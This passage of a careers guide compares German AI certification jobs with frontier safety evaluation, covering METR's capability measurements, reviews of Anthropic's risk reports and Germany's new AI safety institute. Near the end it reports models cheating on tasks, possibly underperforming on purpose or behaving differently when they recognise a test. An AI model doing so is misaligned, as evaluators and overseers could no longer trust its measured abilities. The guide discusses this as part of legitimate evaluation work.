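That makes 69 posts. About two thirds are in the higher service, which normally requires a master's degree. Most of the others are in the grade below, for which a bachelor's degree is usually enough. These posts were planned, and annual budgets decide how many the authorities can fill. Salaries follow public pay scales. According to the bill, each specialist post at the Bundesnetzagentur costs the employer about €111,000 a year, which is more than the salary.

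Market-surveillance staff handle complaints, demand documents from companies and decide what to do about systems that break the rules. At the Bundesnetzagentur, some will run the regulatory sandbox or help other authorities with difficult cases. Few of these posts seem to have been advertised yet. The closest match is a post for a computer scientist at Berlin's data protection authority, the Berliner Beauftragte für Datenschutz und Informationsfreiheit. Its IT team examines complex systems, finds weaknesses and uncovers misuse, though the authority enforces data protection law and not the AI Act.

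Robert Kilian (2026), in *Stellungnahme zum Gesetzesentwurf der Bundesregierung zur Durchführung der Verordnung über Künstliche Intelligenz*, doubted that the 43 posts at the Bundesnetzagentur would be enough. He told the Bundestag that Spain's AI supervisor has about 55 staff for a somewhat narrower set of tasks and a much smaller AI industry. Kilian has an interest in a well-staffed authority because he sits on the board of the German AI companies' association, whose members want quick answers from it. His comparison is still a fair reason to expect more posts later, and the bill provides for a review of staffing.

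Accreditation officials at DAkkS check whether testing companies are competent, impartial and well organised. AI is also changing how those companies work. *Der Einsatz von Künstlicher Intelligenz (KI) in der akkreditierten Konformitätsbewertung* (2026), from the British and German accreditation bodies UKAS and DAkkS, offers guidance to assessors who use AI themselves. It explains how to apply existing requirements, most of which do not mention any particular technology, and adds no new ones. An official might have to decide, for instance, whether a company that lets a language model draft its audit reports still checks them properly. The bill's cost summary has no entry for DAkkS, so the number of AI posts there is unknown.

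### Standards delegate

Standards delegates draft technical text, comment on other people's drafts and negotiate until a committee agrees. Most do this as part of another job. VDE has about 2,000 employees but counts more than 100,000 honorary experts in its network. Companies and institutes send their own specialists and keep paying their salaries, so delegates have no separate pay scale.

People usually join standards committees through an employer that already takes part. Fraunhofer IAIS lists standardisation among the tasks in its job advert, and the TÜV AI.Lab also contributes to standards. There is no general degree requirement, but delegates need enough technical experience to persuade other specialists. German is useful in the national committees, while the European and international ones work mainly in English.

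Full-time posts could open at the Bundesnetzagentur. The agency is meant to take part in standardisation under the law. Kilian argued that sitting on many committees requires dedicated staff, but he found no provision for them in the government's plan.

### What short personal certificates add

TÜV companies also sell courses that end in a personal certificate. TÜV Rheinland alone offers about 50 on AI, according to its *Nachfrage nach KI-Weiterbildung steigt* (2025), and those on coordinating AI in a company and on complying with the AI Act are among the most popular.

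TÜV NORD's AI courses are short. For the title "KI-Manager (TÜV)", TÜV NORD CERT requires vocational training or three years' work in its place, another year of work experience, and a course of at least 40 lessons of 45 minutes (30 hours in total). "KI-Spezialist (TÜV)" requires 36 lessons and an exam. TÜV NORD recommends previous training or experience for it but does not ask for proof. In February 2026, TÜV NORD announced that a "KI-Auditor (TÜV)" course was coming soon.

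A 30-hour course can teach the vocabulary of the AI Act and may help a lawyer or quality manager take on AI at their present company. It cannot replace the ability to design a test or years of audit experience. The adverts from Fraunhofer IAIS and TÜV Rheinland do not ask for a certificate from such a course. TÜV Rheinland does name certificates in an advert for auditors of TISAX, the car industry's information-security scheme, but it asks for established auditor certificates: CISA, CIA or ISO 27001 Lead Auditor.

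For a technical job, a public project that tests an open model for bias or robustness would probably impress an employer more than a short course, and it costs less. Someone who wants audit work would do better to spend the money on lead-auditor training, or find an employer who pays for it.

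## How this work relates to frontier safety evaluation

The jobs described so far mostly concern AI applications with a known purpose. Frontier evaluation concerns the most capable general-purpose models, such as those behind Claude and ChatGPT. Evaluators test these models for dangerous abilities and harmful tendencies, and check whether their safeguards work. Many tests run the model as an agent, which works through a task in many steps using tools such as a web browser or a command line.

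| | Certification in Germany | Frontier evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| What people test | An application in a particular use, or the company behind it | A general-purpose model, often working as an agent |
| Question | Does it meet set requirements? | What could it do, and would anything stop it? |
| Method | Document reviews, interviews, tests against chosen targets | Hard tasks for agents, attacks on safeguards, reviews of the developer's safety arguments |
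| Access | Law or contract obliges the provider to supply the evidence | The developer usually decides what to share |
| Who acts on the result | Provider, buyers, market-surveillance authorities | Mainly the developer, sometimes governments or the EU's AI Office |

The difference between certification and frontier safety evaluation that most affects daily work is the question testers have to answer. A hiring tool meets its fairness target once its selection-rate ratio is high enough, but a frontier evaluator who finds no dangerous ability still has to show that the tests would have found one if the model had it.

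### Measuring what models can do

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is an American non-profit known for measuring the "time horizons" of AI models. Skilled people complete a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and the time they need is used as a measure of each task's difficulty. Models then attempt the same tasks. A model's time horizon is the time people need for tasks that the model completes in 50% of attempts.

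In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues) reported time horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, up from about one hour in March 2025. The paper estimates that time horizons double about every 3.6 months, which is roughly a tenfold increase each year.

A model with a 27-hour horizon still fails half the tasks of that length, and much real work has no answer that anyone can quickly check, so the figure doesn't mean that the model can take over three days of somebody's job. METR therefore added tasks that depend on judgement. In one of them, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). That result is encouraging,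 for now, for people who want to work in evaluation design.

Evaluators also struggle to write tests that are hard enough. In June, METR (2026) ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks before the model's release. The model solved some tasks that no public model METR had tested had solved. METR could not set an upper limit on the model's abilities with these tasks and said it would need more hard ones. METR still judged that the model probably could not fully automate research projects lasting several weeks, partly because the results fitted the existing trend and partly because of extra information from Anthropic.

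### Judging a developer's safety claim

Some frontier evaluation looks much more like an audit. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, sets out the company's case that its models pose little risk of catastrophe through misalignment (pursuing aims their developers did not intend). Its numbered claims include that the models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities and that severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. To support the second claim, Anthropic cites its experience with earlier models, its training methods and its alignment tests.

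In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed for METR whether Anthropic's evidence supported its conclusion that the risk was low. Their best guess was that it was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and less because of safeguards and alignment training. The same conclusion about a more capable model would therefore need a better argument. They also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

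An auditor would recognise this way of working, but the terms of the review would be unusual in certification. The three reviewers relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could veto publication or remove any passage. It removed nothing, and METR made only minor changes after Anthropic commented.

METR got far more access for its next assessment, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. This time METR could disclose whether Anthropic had removed anything. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers move faster.

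METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) came out on the same day. METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models of 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Outsiders can read these conclusions but cannot check most of the evidence behind the November assessment.

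### Why notified bodies do not assess these models

Notified bodies work under the AI Act's Article 43 procedures, which cover high-risk AI systems with an intended use. The Act treats general-purpose models separately. A notified body may assess a biometric system that contains such a model, but its certificate covers the system, not the model.

The strictest duties for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Providers must evaluate these models, including through adversarial testing, and reduce any systemic risks they find. They must also report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute* (Pralle, Frei and colleagues, 2026) explains that the EU's AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises these duties across the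 Union, while national security remains each member state's responsibility.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025 describes one way to comply with the EU AI Act. Companies that sign its safety and security chapter agree to have independent external evaluators test their models for systemic risks, in addition to their own tests. They don't have to do this if the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the Code's process, or if they searched early enough and found no qualified evaluator.

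Under the code, qualified evaluators must have expertise in the relevant risk, experience testing models, and adequate information security, and they must protect trade secrets. These conditions don't include accreditation by a body such as DAkkS, so a specialist group like METR can qualify without becoming a certification company. The developer still chooses the evaluator, much as a manufacturer chooses its notified body.

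### Germany's AI Safety and Security Institute

Germany now has a new public body for frontier evaluation, the national AI safety institute DE-AISI. The National Security Council, chaired by Chancellor Friedrich Merz, decided to found it on 8 June 2026. Claude Mythos, an earlier Anthropic model that could find weaknesses in operating systems, had already set off a public debate about attacks on the German financial system. The German government initially had no access to the model, according to Newswav's *Germany to set up national AI safety institute*.

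Germany's AI safety institute began work in Berlin on 31 August (dpa-AFX, *Deutsches KI-Sicherheitsinstitut geht in Berlin an den Start*, 2026). In this first phase it is a "virtual" institute that draws staff and resources from two existing authorities. The BSI covers cybersecurity and the Bundesnetzagentur covers safety more broadly (invest-in.berlin, *Berlin Gets Germany's New AI Safety Institute*, 2026). The digital and interior ministries share responsibility for it.

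The institute is to test capable models, study their effects on security and advise the federal government. It also exchanges technical knowledge with France, the United Kingdom and the AI Office. It has no regulatory powers.

Little is known about jobs at the institute. The ministries named no staff numbers or budget at the launch and did not answer a press inquiry about them, according to *Germany Launches AI Safety Institute AISI to Assess AI Risks* (2026). The Deutscher Bundestag's *Schrittweiser Ausbau des KI-Sicherheitsinstituts AISI* (2026) reports that in late October the government still had no concrete long-term plans for the institute's organisation, staff or funding. The institute does not seem to have advertised posts of its own yet. The posts planned in the KI-MIG bill don't show what jobs it will offer, because the government drafted the bill before deciding to found the institute.

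#### Scope, pay and legal form

In an analysis published by the Institute for Law & AI, Pralle and colleagues consider the scope of the mandate the most important open question. The Security Council's decision seems to refer mainly to cybersecurity, but the digital ministry has announced a broader second phase. Proposals in the German debate would add chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, as well as loss of control over AI. Pralle and colleagues would also include some specialised models, such as genome models that could help design dangerous pathogens, but they warn that too wide a definition could overextend the institute.

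Uncertainty about the mandate could make developers reluctant to share unreleased models. The enforcement powers of the institute's two hosts make this worse. A developer might fear that the Bundesnetzagentur would use what it learned in a voluntary test to ask the Commission to act against the company. The agency's powers could also grow because, according to the Bundesnetzagentur, the federal states may transfer their own supervision of AI systems to it.

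Pralle and colleagues suggest that the institute share only general findings with the two authorities and keep confidential information about individual developers to itself. That would be hard while the authorities' own staff make up the institute.

Pay is the other obstacle. Germany's *Besserstellungsverbot* generally stops federally funded bodies from paying staff more than comparable federal employees earn. Pralle and colleagues cite an industry report that found a 45% rise in pay for AI safety and alignment specialists since 2023. Britain's AI Security Institute pays more than the rest of the civil service and has £66 million a year.

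They therefore favour a limited company (GmbH) owned by the federal government and modelled on SPRIND, the federal agency for disruptive innovation. By law, SPRIND can decide for itself to pay more where there are compelling reasons, and it can carry over 30% of its annual federal funding into later years. Parliament would have to grant DE-AISI these freedoms by law, because the legal form alone would not provide them. It is an open question whether a public authority could get similar freedoms.

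Bitkom, the digital industry association, wants at least €100 million for the first two years and a legal exception to the pay rule (*AI Security Institute*, 2026). The location could also change, since the government has chosen Berlin only for the first phase and Saarland still hopes to host the second.

### The TÜV call for tests before release

On 21 September 2026 the TÜV-Verband called for compulsory tests of especially powerful models before they enter the market. Public authorities or independent testing organisations with a public mandate could carry out the tests. The association also published a white paper with the TÜV AI.Lab, *Frontier-KI sicher gestalten*, which calls for independent tests, the development of testing expertise and binding international safety rules.

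The association's members would be obvious candidates for this work. The Lobbyregister's *Auslegung und Anpassung der Durchführungsbestimmungen zum EU AI Act* (2024) records that the association also promotes third-party testing and notified bodies when it lobbies on the AI Act. Its argument still has merit, because METR could publish its October review only because Anthropic allowed it to, and a legal duty would remove that dependence. The association also asks for more resources for the AI Office and DE-AISI, which would not directly bring its members any business.

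It is much less clear whether the TÜV companies could do the tests. The closest skill they advertise is penetration testing, in which specialists attack a system to find its weak points. TÜV Rheinland's *KI-Systeme effektiv absichern* (2025) promotes such tests for chatbots and other systems built on language models. These tests help a company secure its product, but they don't measure what an attacker could do with a model, or what the model could do on its own.

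The TÜV AI.Lab is small, and the TÜV companies do not appear to have published any tests of frontier models for dangerous abilities. A public mandate could give them access to the models, but they would still have to hire or train evaluators. Even METR, which specialises in this work, ran out of sufficiently hard tasks for Mythos 5.

### What transfers and what people must learn separately

Test design transfers well, because frontier evaluators also have to choose metrics, justify their test data and rule out chance.

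Experience with evidence and documentation is also useful, particularly for reviewing safety claims. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5, it had the company answer an "assurance checklist". The answers made METR more confident that its test results were not misleading, according to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025). Auditors also learn to stay independent of a client and to record what they could not see. Knowledge of EU law helps with work involving the code of practice and the AI Office, but probably less with a technical job at an American evaluator.

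Certification work rarely teaches people to build tests for agents. Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a model could break into a small company's network:

1. The evaluator starts with a threat model, which sets out who might attack, what harm they could do and which steps are difficult without AI.
2. An engineer builds a simulated network, gives the model suitable tools and writes a program that detects a successful break-in.
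3. Security specialists attempt the same task, so that the team knows how hard it is.
4. The model makes many attempts. The team reads the records to see whether it failed for lack of ability, because a tool broke, or because it misunderstood the instructions.
5. The team improves the instructions and tools and tries again. Evaluators call this elicitation: getting a model to show its full ability.

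Suppose the model fails all 20 attempts. A model with a true success rate of 14% would still do so about 5% of the time (0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05), so the test cannot rule out a success rate of nearly 14%. An attacker with a 14% chance per attempt would have a 95% chance of getting in at least once in 20 tries. Better tools might raise the success rate further, so a failed break-in is weak evidence of safety unless the team has worked hard on elicitation.

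A model may also underperform on purpose or behave differently because it recognises a test. Anthropic lists test recognition among the limitations of its own risk assessment. When METR evaluated GPT-5, it used AI to review the model's reasoning. The review exposed many cases of cheating and helped METR conclude that the model was probably not underperforming strategically. People who assess hiring software rarely have to consider whether it is trying to mislead them.

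Job adverts show a similar mix of shared and separate skills. In *Cyber Security Researcher*, Britain's AI Security Institute advertised for someone to build difficult tasks for AI agents and help with the threat model. Every candidate must be able to evaluate frontier systems as they are released. The job overlaps a little with the post at Fraunhofer IAIS, where one research question is how to protect AI against deliberate manipulation. But the Fraunhofer work starts from legal requirements, whereas the British researcher looks for abilities that no regulation lists. Two adverts can't represent the whole job market, though the difference is consistent with the work METR publishes.

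### Starting in certification or applying directly

The main reason to start in certification is that jobs are available in Germany, some with paid training. Fluent German is an advantage in these jobs, though it is of little use to a British or American evaluator. A post at the BSI or the Bundesnetzagentur might also lead to DE-AISI, since the institute draws on both. If European lawmakers ever require independent tests before release, they will need people who understand both models and formal assessment.

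The risk of this route is spending years on work that teaches little about frontier models. An auditor of AI management systems may never test a frontier model. The Fraunhofer post includes technical testing, so it is a much better start.

Applying directly makes more sense for someone who can already program well and run experiments with language models. Evaluators learn elicitation and task-building mainly through practice, and the code of practice does not require a background in certification. However, the British post is in London, where most Germans now need a visa, and it is not yet clear how many people DE-AISI will hire. No statistics seem to exist on moves from certification to frontier evaluation, so it is unclear how often the indirect route works.

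An application takes a few evenings, and a rejection does not rule out a job in certification. The Fraunhofer contract, by comparison, initially runs for two years. If models' time horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months, they would grow about a hundredfold in that time, so anyone who takes such a job and still hopes to move into frontier evaluation should keep testing current models on the side.
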